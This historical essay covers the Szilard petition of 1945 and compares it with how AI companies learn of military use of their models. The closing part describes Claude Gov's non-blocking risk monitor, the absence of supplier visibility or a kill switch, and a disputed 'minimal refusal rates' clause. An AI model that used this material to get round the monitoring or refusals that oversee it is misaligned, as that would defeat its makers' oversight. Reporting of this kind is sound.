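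The meaning of the result depends on what voters understood by "a military demonstration in Japan". It could mean dropping one bomb on a real target and then pausing. The contrast with the "experimental" demonstration in the third option suggests this, and so does the phrase "full use", which implies that the demonstration would itself be a partial use. But it could also mean exploding a bomb over Japanese territory where the country's leaders would see it and few people would die. Bush and Conant had used "demonstration" in a similar way in a September 1944 letter to Stimson, which Knebel and Bailey quote. They proposed a demonstration that "might be over enemy territory" or in the United States, before direct military use. Daniels did not define the term, so two people could have chosen the second option while expecting very different numbers of deaths.

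Nichols counted these votes as support for the bombing. When he forwarded the petitions to Groves on 25 July, he wrote that "the more informed individuals" backed the existing plans, and cited the 15 percent for the first option and the 46 percent for the second. In his 1987 book he added them together and concluded that 61 percent had favoured using the bomb on Japan "in a military setting". In 1960, *U.S. News and World Report* instead added the 46 percent to the 26 percent for the third option, and reported that 72 percent had wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before the bomb was used in combat.

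*U.S. News* had the better case, because its total describes something both groups of voters chose. The existing plan was to bomb a city without warning and drop more bombs as they became ready. Even if everyone who picked the second option wanted to hit a real target, they also wanted a pause afterwards to let Japan surrender. Only the 23 people who chose the first option clearly endorsed leaving the matter to the military. But only 19 people chose the options that ruled out military use, far fewer than the 59 who had signed Szilard's first draft. Unless most of those signers did not vote, many must have thought they could sign the petition and still accept some use of the bomb.

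The poll could not measure support for Szilard's petition, because none of its five options mentioned publishing surrender terms, which became his main condition five days later.

### From Szilard to Stimson's office

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House, but colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. He put one of the signed sheets in a sealed envelope and asked that nobody open it except the person authorised to open the President's mail. The documents then moved as follows:

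- **19 July.** Szilard gives the petition to Compton.
- **24 July.** Compton sends it to Nichols, with a memorandum describing Szilard's campaign as a failed attempt to prevent any use of the bomb.
- **25 July.** Nichols sends the petitions, the counter-petition and the poll results to Groves. On the same day General Thomas Handy, acting as Army Chief of Staff while Marshall is in Germany, orders the Air Forces to drop the first bomb on one of four Japanese cities as soon as weather permits after about 3 August.
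- **1 August.** Groves's office delivers the papers to Stimson's office.
- **6 August.** An American aircraft bombs Hiroshima.

The bombing order went out while the petition was still on its way to Groves. Compton had kept the petition for five days, and Groves then kept it for a week. Gest believes that Groves devised the long route to keep the petition from Truman, and the museum agrees. This is plausible, since an officer could have flown the papers to Washington overnight, but no known document gives the reason for either delay.

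Nichols recommended forwarding the petitions to the President "with the proper comments", because he thought this would make it "more nearly possible to control the individual activities of the various scientists" and keep them to official channels. He also believed that the papers, taken together, supported the bombing. Groves did not follow his deputy's written advice until the week of the attack, and even then he sent the petitions only as far as Stimson's office.

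Accounts differ about where Stimson was when the petition arrived. The museum places him in Europe with Truman on 1 August. Gest also puts him in Europe that day, but later says he had returned from Potsdam by 30 July. The later statement is right, because Stimson cabled Truman from Washington on 30 July about the announcement they would make after the bombing. So the Secretary of War was in the country, and probably in the building, when the petition reached his office, while Truman was still abroad.

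The best record of what happened next is a memorandum that Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote for the files on 24 May 1946. Arneson listed the reasons for not sending the petition to the White House: the proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb, the scientists had had "adequate opportunity" to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the President was out of the country. He concluded that "no useful purpose" would have been served by forwarding the papers, but did not name the person who made the decision. According to Gest, Harrison put the papers in the secret file.

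Arneson's second reason for not delivering the petition was that the scientists could already present their views through the Panel, which the petition bypassed. Compton had assured the scientists in Chicago of this in June, but the Panel had then advised against what many of them wanted. Arneson also described the petition as asking that the bomb "not be used in the present war", without mentioning its conditions. He may have been repeating Compton's description, or he may not have read the text closely.

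There is no evidence that Truman saw the petition, and Gest found no later comment on it by Truman or Stimson. A few objections apparently got through. Knebel and Bailey cite a letter to the President in which O. C. Brewster, an engineer involved in production, wrote that "this thing must not be permitted to exist on earth." They also mention a dissent by Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, who had sat on the Interim Committee and wanted to warn Japan.

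### Groves looks for evidence

On 4 July, the date on many copies of Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what he and Szilard had discussed when they met in Washington in May 1943. He said that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security", and Groves was gathering facts "to prevent any unjustified action". *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Cherwell, 1945) contains both sides of the exchange. If Szilard had given away secrets, Groves could have had him prosecuted under the Espionage Act.

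Cherwell's reply of 12 July did not help him. Cherwell recalled that Szilard had complained about compartmentalization and worried aloud about an arms race, but said that Szilard's security "was good to the point of brusqueness". When Cherwell had asked about a technical point from their earlier work together at Oxford, Szilard had refused to discuss it because he now worked for the American government.

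This inquiry began before the bombings, so the museum is wrong to describe it as punishment that followed them. It is also doubtful that the petition prompted the inquiry. Szilard had only just begun to circulate the petition when Groves wrote to Cherwell, and Groves had disliked and distrusted him for years. Security officers in Chicago may already have reported the petition, but Groves did not mention it to Cherwell.

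The Army kept track of the other signers too. Two lists in the same archive file as the petition give their jobs and often the dates they left the project, and grade each person as "Important" or "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition and its signers' names, thinks officials drew up one list in late 1945 and the other in late 1946, and concludes that they used them to retaliate. Kirstein, who studied the same lists, sees continued surveillance but "no evidence of a post-petition purge". The lists don't show what officials did with them. The museum writes that few signers were able to go on working on weapons after the war, because some could not get security clearance and others objected to the work. It gives no figures, and many of the seventy were in Chicago only for the war.

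### Keeping the petition secret

After Hiroshima made the bomb public, Szilard saw no reason to keep the petition secret. On 11 August he told an Army officer in Chicago that he would treat it as unclassified unless he heard by the evening of the 13th that it contained a military secret. He thought he had the project's approval and offered the text to the journal *Science*, but on 25 August he had to telegraph the editors that he could not release it.

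Groves wanted the petition classified as secret again. Szilard asked for the reason in writing and got a three-page letter stamped "Secret". The officer who wrote it could not say what was in Groves's mind, but supposed the reason was that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project, which might have slowed the work. He also warned Szilard that publishing the petition would break his employment contract with the University of Chicago.

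Szilard protested to Robert Hutchins, the university's chancellor, pointing out that the project's definition of "secret" was much broader than the Espionage Act's and covered information that might harm "the prestige of any governmental activity". He was not against secrecy as such, and told Hutchins that he had opposed even the authorised release of secret technical information. He had also warned the government against publishing its own technical history of the project, which he thought inconsistent with its attitude on related issues. But the petition contained no technical information, and could reveal only that some of the people who built the bomb had objected to how the government meant to use it.

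In June 1946 the pacifist A. J. Muste, who had been pressing for publication, told the editor of the *Bulletin* that the War Department now seemed to leave the decision to the signers. But the petition stayed classified. Gest dates its release to September 1958, while Knebel and Bailey wrote in 1963 that the project's files had been secret for eighteen years. The stamps on Szilard's covering letter, from the same file, probably explain the difference. They cite a Defense Department directive of 27 September 1958 as the authority for declassifying the letter, but an archivist dated the stamp 3 November 1961. The letter was thus declassified three years after the directive that allowed it, and Knebel and Bailey reported on the wider files in *Look* two years later.

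## What did the atomic scientists' petitions change?

Szilard's petition had no effect on the bombing, since as far as anyone knows Truman never saw it. Compton and Groves held on to it for most of two weeks. If they had passed it on promptly, any effect would have depended on what Truman already knew and what he still had to decide.

### Could prompt delivery have mattered?

The petition could have reached Truman in time. A courier took Groves's 18 July report on the New Mexico test to Potsdam, Germany, and it reached Stimson on the 21st, as Wellerstein notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a study of Truman and the bomb. Szilard gave the petition to Compton on the 19th. A courier could have delivered it to Potsdam by about the 23rd, two days before the bombing order and three days before the Allies published their surrender terms.

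But by then there was little left to decide, because Truman had agreed before Potsdam that the Army would use the bomb as soon as it was ready, according to the National Security Archive (2017). Officials also had a stake in going ahead. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard of nobody, and that flinching would make a mess of everything, including "the reputations of everyone who had authorized or urged" the work. Byers quotes this from Groves's record of the conversation.

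The scientists' fears about the future were not new to the men in charge either. On 25 April, nearly seven weeks before Franck's group finished its report, Stimson gave Truman a memorandum warning that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed" and that the American monopoly would not last. Harrison summarised the group's report for Stimson in June, but according to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report itself.

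One strong objection reached Stimson before the Interim Committee gave its advice. It was the letter to the President that Knebel and Bailey found in the files, written by Oswald Brewster, an engineer who worked on uranium separation for a contractor, the Kellex Corporation, and had supported the race against Germany. The journalist Greg Mitchell recounts in *The Amazing Saga of Manhattan Project Engineer* that Brewster sent the 3,000-word letter through Army channels to Truman, Stimson and Byrnes on 24 May. It isn't clear that Truman read his copy. Stimson took the letter seriously enough to pass it to General Marshall just before the committee met the scientists on 31 May, but the committee still recommended bombing without warning.

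Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, may have gone further and urged Truman in person to give Japan a warning. The historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that he did, and that Truman replied that he had already examined the question thoroughly. According to Burr, Bernstein counters that Bard later denied the meeting and that the White House appointment logs support the denial.

Historians also disagree about whether Truman was making a choice that a petition could have influenced. Burr quotes Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin as saying that Truman made "a real decision" between forms of diplomacy and warfare. Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used, and Norris calls it a decision not to override existing plans. The petition would seem to have had a better chance if Alperovitz and Sherwin are right, because a president weighing alternatives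 might listen to another argument. But Alperovitz also believes Truman and his advisers were thinking mainly of the Soviet Union. Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". A warning that the bomb would alarm other powers would not have deterred people who were counting on that effect.

### What Truman thought the target was

In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein argues that Truman did not take part in the decision to use the bomb and misunderstood the one major decision he did make. Stimson wanted to keep Kyoto, the old capital, off the target list, and Truman supported him. Wellerstein thinks Truman saw this as a choice between a city and a military base, and believed until 8 August that Hiroshima was the base.

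Wellerstein's main evidence is Truman's journal entry for 25 July, in which Truman wrote that "the target will be a purely military one" and that women and children were not the target. Wellerstein takes this as an honest record of what Truman thought he and Stimson had agreed, while other scholars have often read it as self-deception or as a sign that Truman did not grasp the bomb's power. In support of Wellerstein's reading, Publishers Weekly's review of his book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, mentions that Stimson's notes of his briefings never record him telling Truman that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement Truman received named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target. Wellerstein also told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had seen no contemporaneous evidence that Truman saw the final order to bomb. Truman's handwritten reply to Stimson's memorandum of 30 July 1945 approved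 the release of a public statement, though it is easily mistaken for such an order.

Truman gave a different account in a letter of January 1953, *Truman's Reflections on the Atomic Bombings*, where he claimed to have asked Stimson about targets and given the order himself. But he wrote it more than seven years after the bombings, when he already had a reputation as the man who decided. A better objection to Wellerstein's reading comes from Stimson's record of his talk with Truman on 6 June. Stimson reported the committee's advice that day, and also raised his doubts about bombing cities and the difficulty of finding targets for the atomic bomb. A careful listener would have realised that the target might be a city. Truman may not have been listening carefully, but Wellerstein's case depends on what Truman understood, which documents rarely show. Wellerstein admits to making interpretive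 leaps and does not claim that his reading is final.

If Wellerstein is right, a plain description of the target might have moved Truman more than any argument about an arms race. Szilard's first draft came close to one when it referred to "the destruction of Japanese cities". Kirstein shows that he replaced this phrase with "attacks by atomic bombs" in the final version. He also cut the line about annihilating cities. These were the words most likely to make Truman ask Stimson what Hiroshima was. Szilard could not have named the city himself because the target list was secret, but Oppenheimer could have, since he had worked with the Target Committee.

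If the petition had been delivered promptly, Truman would most likely have shown it to Stimson or Byrnes, heard that the coming declaration dealt with surrender terms, and let the operation continue. There is a small chance that he would have asked about the target and postponed the attack or changed where the bomb fell. He showed that he was capable of intervening on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, when he told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids". Szilard had asked in the petition that the use of the bomb "be decided by you". Truman did decide it from that day, but because of what he had learned about Hiroshima, not because of anything the scientists had written.

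### The scientists go to Congress

Rabinowitch remembered feeling in 1945 that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists, who could write to Washington or go there but never got a reaction. After Hiroshima they could also talk to reporters and members of Congress. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, an essay by the political scientist John Mark Hansen, describes them lecturing, writing articles and founding associations. Szilard and John Simpson, a young physicist who had signed the petition, were among the leaders. Rabinowitch helped start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In November 1945 groups from the project's main sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists.

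The movement would probably have arisen without the petition. Almost nobody at Los Alamos had a chance to sign it, yet about five hundred people there came to a meeting on 30 August 1945 and agreed to form their own association. William Higinbotham, a Los Alamos scientist, became the federation's first chairman. The Chicago dissenters did have a head start, since they had spent months working out their views on secrecy and international control.

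The scientists' first big fight was over the May-Johnson bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on 3 October 1945. War Department lawyers had drafted it for the Interim Committee. The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, allowed serving military officers to fill these posts, and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. May held one day of hearings and expected a quick vote.

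Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence sent a telegram supporting the bill. Herbert Anderson, a younger physicist in Chicago, wrote to Higinbotham that his confidence in the Scientific Panel was shaken. Its members had told their colleagues to have faith in them and not to try to influence the legislation, and Anderson guessed that the Army had duped the panel. In June the Met Lab had relied on Compton's assurance about a hearing without knowing what the Interim Committee had already advised, but this time the scientists could read the bill themselves.

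The scientists won a second day of hearings on the May-Johnson bill, at which Szilard and Anderson testified, and they kept up the pressure on members of Congress and the press. The bill stalled, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control of atomic energy, which Truman came to support.

White House and budget officials also objected to the Army's bill, saying its administrator would be too independent of the President, and senators were quarrelling over which committee should handle the subject. According to Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Truman wanted to keep the bomb under his own authority and resisted the military as far as politics allowed. May had been close to pushing the bill through his committee before most of Congress had thought about it. The scientists' protests delayed it, which gave the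 other objections time to take effect. This delay is much better evidence of the scientists' influence than anything connected with the petition.

### What civilian control meant

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. At the start of 1947 the Army handed the project's plants, laboratories and bombs to a new Atomic Energy Commission. The President appointed its five full-time civilian members, and the Senate confirmed them. A General Advisory Committee of nine outsiders advised the commission on scientific and technical questions, so scientists had a permanent channel to the people in charge.

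The armed forces still kept a good deal of influence. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with broad powers to review the commission's work. After a public outcry, Congress settled on a weaker Military Liaison Committee. The commission had to consult this committee on all military applications of atomic energy, and the committee could appeal decisions it opposed through the service secretaries to the President. The Act also required a military officer to head the commission's weapons division and let the President transfer bombs to the armed forces whenever he thought it necessary.

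The new law was almost as secretive as the May-Johnson bill it replaced. This was a considerable defeat for the many scientists who had opposed the bill largely because of its secrecy rules, even though they had succeeded in stopping it. The law's new category of "restricted data" covered almost all information about making atomic weapons or their materials, no matter who discovered it. A person who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

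The American stockpile grew under civilian control, from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to about 300 in 1950. The campaign had changed who supervised the work and who could order a transfer of weapons, but the main product was still bombs.

### The failure of international control

Franck's group had cared most about an international agreement. Officials considered the idea, but no agreement followed. Stimson moved towards the group's position after the bombings. In a *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of 11 September 1945, he proposed approaching the Soviet Union directly about controlling the bomb, and argued that the United States could not use it to force political change there. In March 1946, State Department consultants, with Oppenheimer as their leading scientist, proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous stages of atomic production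 everywhere.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, a choice Ross counts among Truman's missteps. Baruch added a condition that countries could not veto punishment for violations. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and rejected inspections on the scale the Americans proposed. In a 1947 letter held by the UC San Diego Library, Szilard wrote that the two countries had "reached a deadlock".

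The Franck Report's forecast of an arms race held up well. It expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, though longer to draw level, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The forecast's accuracy does not show whether the report's remedy would have worked. The attack on Hiroshima may have destroyed the trust an agreement needed, and Burr holds that the bombings hastened the Soviet project. But the Soviet leaders knew about the American bomb from spies and had begun their own programme during the war, so they might well have distrusted an American offer even after a demonstration.

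### The hydrogen bomb as a test

If the scientists lost in 1945 mainly because secrecy kept them ignorant and Groves controlled their mail, they should have done better in 1949. That autumn the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether the United States should answer the Soviet atomic test with an urgent hydrogen bomb programme. The bomb would use an atomic explosion to start fusion in forms of hydrogen and would have no obvious upper limit on its power. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose members included Conant, Fermi and Rabi. They had access to the secret data, knew what the weapon would be for, and had the job of giving advice.

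All eight members present at the end of October advised against the hydrogen bomb programme. Nobody yet had a workable design, and the bomb seemed to need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, which would take up reactor capacity that could make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. The members also objected on moral grounds. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the country should never build it. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

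This advice got much further than Szilard's petition. Three of the five commissioners agreed with the committee and told Truman so. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff and influential members of Congress wanted the weapon, and Teller and Lawrence lobbied hard for it. Truman referred the question to the Secretaries of State and Defense and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. When the three met him on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb. They said yes, and within about seven minutes he approved the work. The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb*, another review of Wellerstein's book, attributes the decision to domestic politics and the fear that the Soviets would build one first.

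The advisers in 1949 were informed and got a hearing, but still lost. The comparison with 1945 is imperfect, because by 1949 the rival power already had an atomic bomb and prominent scientists were arguing for the new weapon. But a weapon that nobody knew how to make should have been easier to stop than one that was nearly ready to drop, so better access in 1945 would probably not have been enough either.

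The 1949 debate also took place almost entirely in secret, so the opponents could not campaign as scientists had against the May-Johnson bill, their one clear success. In that campaign, the scientists could read the proposal, speak publicly, and find allies in Congress who had their own reasons to agree. Twelve physicists, including Bethe, did ask the public to support a pledge never to use the hydrogen bomb first, but only on 4 February 1950, four days after Truman announced his decision.

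Oppenheimer's advice not to develop the hydrogen bomb was one of the matters held against him at his 1954 security hearing. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History suggests that Szilard's petition contributed to the military distrust behind such investigations, but it offers no evidence for this.

### Did the scientists create the norm against nuclear use?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Hansen, who recommends the atomic scientists as a model for AI developers, writes that the arrangements they fostered "helped make that first use of nuclear weapons the only use". He points to their part in the 1946 Act and in later campaigns for test bans and arms control. But he does not identify an occasion when a leader considered using the bomb and held back because of the scientists.

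Other explanations have at least as much support. Burr thinks the bombings themselves may have shaped the taboo by showing everyone what the weapon did. After 1949 American leaders also had to consider Soviet retaliation. Wellerstein gives most weight to Truman's shock at discovering what he had allowed. He recounts in *What You May Not Know About Truman* that military leaders pressed Truman for access to the bombs in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Truman refused, telling them that "this isn't a military weapon" and that its purpose was to wipe out women, children and unarmed people.

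This sounds like the petition's first draft, but there is no sign that Truman got the idea from the scientists. He was already writing about sparing women and children on 25 July 1945, when the petition had only just reached Groves. If scientists affected the norm, they more likely did so through the public. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons played a large part in developing the norm, and scientists were prominent in that movement. But the movement's influence came mostly in the 1950s and later, and the scientists' share is hard to separate from that of churches, peace groups and governments without bombs.

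The 1946 Act is another possible connection. The commission held the bombs in 1948, so Truman only had to leave them there. But the Act allowed him to transfer them to the military, and he did transfer a small number during the Korean War. His own choice, more than the law, therefore kept the rest in civilian custody. A President with the same views could probably have done much the same under the May-Johnson bill, though a commission that included generals might have made it harder.

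Ross wishes that Wellerstein had traced Truman's influence into later administrations, and the argument about civilian custody doesn't cover them either. Under Eisenhower, most of the American stockpile passed to the armed forces, and they did not use it. Civilian custody may have mattered in the first few years, but it cannot explain why the weapons went unused in the decades that followed.

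## What can AI researchers find out about how their models are used?

The physicists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 knew what it was for, because it had only one use. An AI lab researcher who objects to a particular military use of a model must first find out whether anyone is using it that way. Sometimes the company knows and does not tell its staff, as Groves did not tell Bethe about Truk. But when the model runs on a classified network, the company often doesn't know either.

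### From the laboratory to the officer

The best-documented route to the Pentagon is that of Claude, Anthropic's model. The US government banned Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its red lines against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, and both sides then had to explain how Claude had reached the Pentagon. The steps below draw on Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which mostly favoured the company.

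1. Researchers train a general-purpose model, which has no particular customer yet.
2. The company adapts the model for government. Anthropic built its "Claude Gov" models with feedback from national security agencies, which wanted better handling of classified material, stronger skills in certain languages and better analysis of cybersecurity data.
3. The company agrees terms with a customer. Anthropic began working through other national security contractors in 2024 and signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office in 2025.
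4. The Pentagon or a contractor installs the model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it first. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
5. An officer or analyst types a request, sometimes inside a program that another company built. Anthropic cannot see it.

Someone who trains a model knows its abilities and weaknesses but may never see a government contract. The sales staff who negotiate the contract know who the customer is and what the terms allow. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. A researcher who read those terms would learn which uses were allowed, but not how the customer was using Claude.

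An AI company knows less about how its model is used when a contractor sits between it and the customer. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armed forces and intelligence agencies, builds Anthropic's model Claude into its products and has its own contracts with the Pentagon. How much Anthropic learns about the use of those products depends on what Palantir is allowed and willing to share.

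Anthropic can't see how its model is used on the classified network. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can spot harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores for prompts. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. The company also can't alter the installed model or shut it down. The District Court called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

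Anthropic had an obvious motive to say all this. The Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage Claude in wartime, and the less the company could see or alter, the weaker that accusation was. In April, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a second court that it had no visibility and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed the model. But the Pentagon, which controls the systems and had a strong motive to contradict the company, instead backed away from its claim about secret access. These facts are therefore about as well established as anything outsiders know about military AI.

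In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic became aware of this and worked with its partners to fix it. The episode suggests how a supplier can learn more about use on an ordinary system, since a customer who complains about a refusal has to say roughly what it was asking for. Claude Gov refuses less, so its users probably make fewer such complaints.

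### "API access only"

Managers at Google DeepMind reassured staff who worried about a military deal by saying the military would get only "API access", according to Alex Turner, a research scientist who left after Google signed such a deal in April 2026. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. When a business uses Google's Gemini model this way, its requests normally go to Google's computers, which send back the answers. Google can scan the traffic and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. A researcher who was told the military would get only API access would therefore naturally assume that Google would monitor how it used the model.

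Turner thinks this picture is wrong. He guesses that Google supplies servers that run Gemini inside the government's secure computing cluster, with no connection back to Google. Military software would still send its requests through an API, but the API would run inside that cluster. If so, the managers told the truth, but their phrase implied supervision that did not exist.

Turner, a critic of the deal, inferred this set-up and did not see it himself. His inference is reasonable, because a commander would hardly send secret plans to Google in readable form, and the court record shows that Anthropic's model was similarly cut off from its maker. The managers may have meant something narrower, such as that the customer could query Gemini but not retrain it, or they may have pictured the same thing as their staff. The promise to Los Alamos recruits of access "through Dr. Conant" had a similar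 weakness.

### What the released contracts show

A full contract would be better evidence than a phrase, but outsiders could not read one for a long time. In March 2026 The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of its military agreement, so nobody could verify the company's claims about it. More came out in September, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that the site had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

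The documents cover agreements that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, along with later amendments. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes from logistics to "warfighting".

The Pentagon and the companies were to exchange information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans, brief officials on what their models could do, and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated situation. Google also agreed to hold seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use the technology.

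Some people at these companies could therefore learn a good deal about intended uses. But the military may later use a model differently from how it described in a mission briefing. The Intercept found it unclear what oversight, if any, the companies have once the Pentagon has the software. Some of the briefings were also classified, so the employees who attended those could not have repeated what they heard to the colleagues who train the models.

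An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, lets the company place engineers with the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as the commands that direct operations. Engineers there might see exactly how people use the model, but they presumably could not describe it to colleagues back at the office. They would be in much the same position as Parsons, who knew more about the bomb's targets than most of the physicists around him at Los Alamos.

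The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The section may give OpenAI some information about how the military uses its model, or it may only describe how the military supervises itself. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks, so this is only weak evidence that the companies have no such section.

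Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, told the site that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contract language that the article quotes is vaguer. It mentions "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", and a researcher who read that passage could not tell whether "autonomous systems" meant weapons or, for example, driverless supply trucks.

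The contracts also require the companies to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, considers this a conflict of interest. Forecasting is also difficult because the companies cannot observe how their models perform in the settings where mistakes would do the most harm. The Pentagon can observe this, but may not understand what it sees. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that many military AI systems are proprietary, and questions whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor their performance.

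### The disputed refusal clause

Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one of the released documents, an updated OpenAI contract labelled P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Refusals matter more than usual on a classified network, because the supplier can't monitor requests or enforce its terms there. A model that the supplier's researchers have trained to decline certain requests will still tend to decline them on such a network.

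OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract does not contain it. There was some reason to doubt this, because The Intercept had asked for final documents only and none of those it received was marked "draft". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February also indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

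The Pentagon's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing it first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after Biddle and his colleagues contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". The Pentagon eventually adopted OpenAI's position that officials had released draft material by mistake and that the final contract had no such clause.

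OpenAI may well be right. Government offices do send out the wrong files, and the February signatures could belong to a later text with the same number. The signed text would settle the question. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause. A request for fewer refusals is not sinister in itself. An analyst may have good reason to ask about things that a model should not discuss with the public, and Anthropic openly says that it made Claude Gov less likely to refuse. But the Pentagon's own lawyer gave two answers within hours, so an OpenAI researcher who had spent months teaching a model when to refuse would have struggled to find out what the company had agreed to.

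### Asking about Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. A person familiar with the assault told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had used Claude and Palantir's technology to prepare for it. Two sources in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) said the military also used Claude during the operation. None of these sources explained what Claude did, and Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* still called its role unclear in late February.

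After the raid, someone from Anthropic talked to someone from Palantir about it, and accounts of the conversation differ. A senior official claimed in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that an Anthropic executive had contacted Palantir and asked, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the raid had involved Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that the exchange happened during a regular check-in between the two companies, which makes it sound less like a protest.

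Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the company had raised no such concerns and had not discussed the raid with Palantir beyond routine conversations. The District Court later considered what seems to be the same episode, without naming the country. It found nothing in the government's record showing whether the executive was worried about morality, legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon Anthropic did not object.

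If the officials are right that the executive asked whether the military had used Claude, then the executive did not know. That fits the court record but contradicts Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*. In that article, an unnamed source said Anthropic had "visibility into classified and unclassified usage" and was confident that all of it followed the rules. The source may not have worked for Anthropic, or may have meant that contractors kept the company informed. An Anthropic employee who read the article in February would have found it comforting and had no easy way to learn that it was probably wrong.

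Asking also turned out to be risky. In the memorandum that justified treating Anthropic as a security risk, Michael complained that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He also accused the company of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to a meeting in December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic said the military would have to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. Anthropic would have learned about some of the most sensitive uses of its model from such calls. In August the court ruled that the government's measures were unlawful retaliation, but a supplier that had followed the dispute might still hesitate to ask contractors how they had used its model.

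### Iran and the school in Minab

American strikes on Iran began on 28 February, the day after the government announced its ban on Claude, which the military was still using. In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

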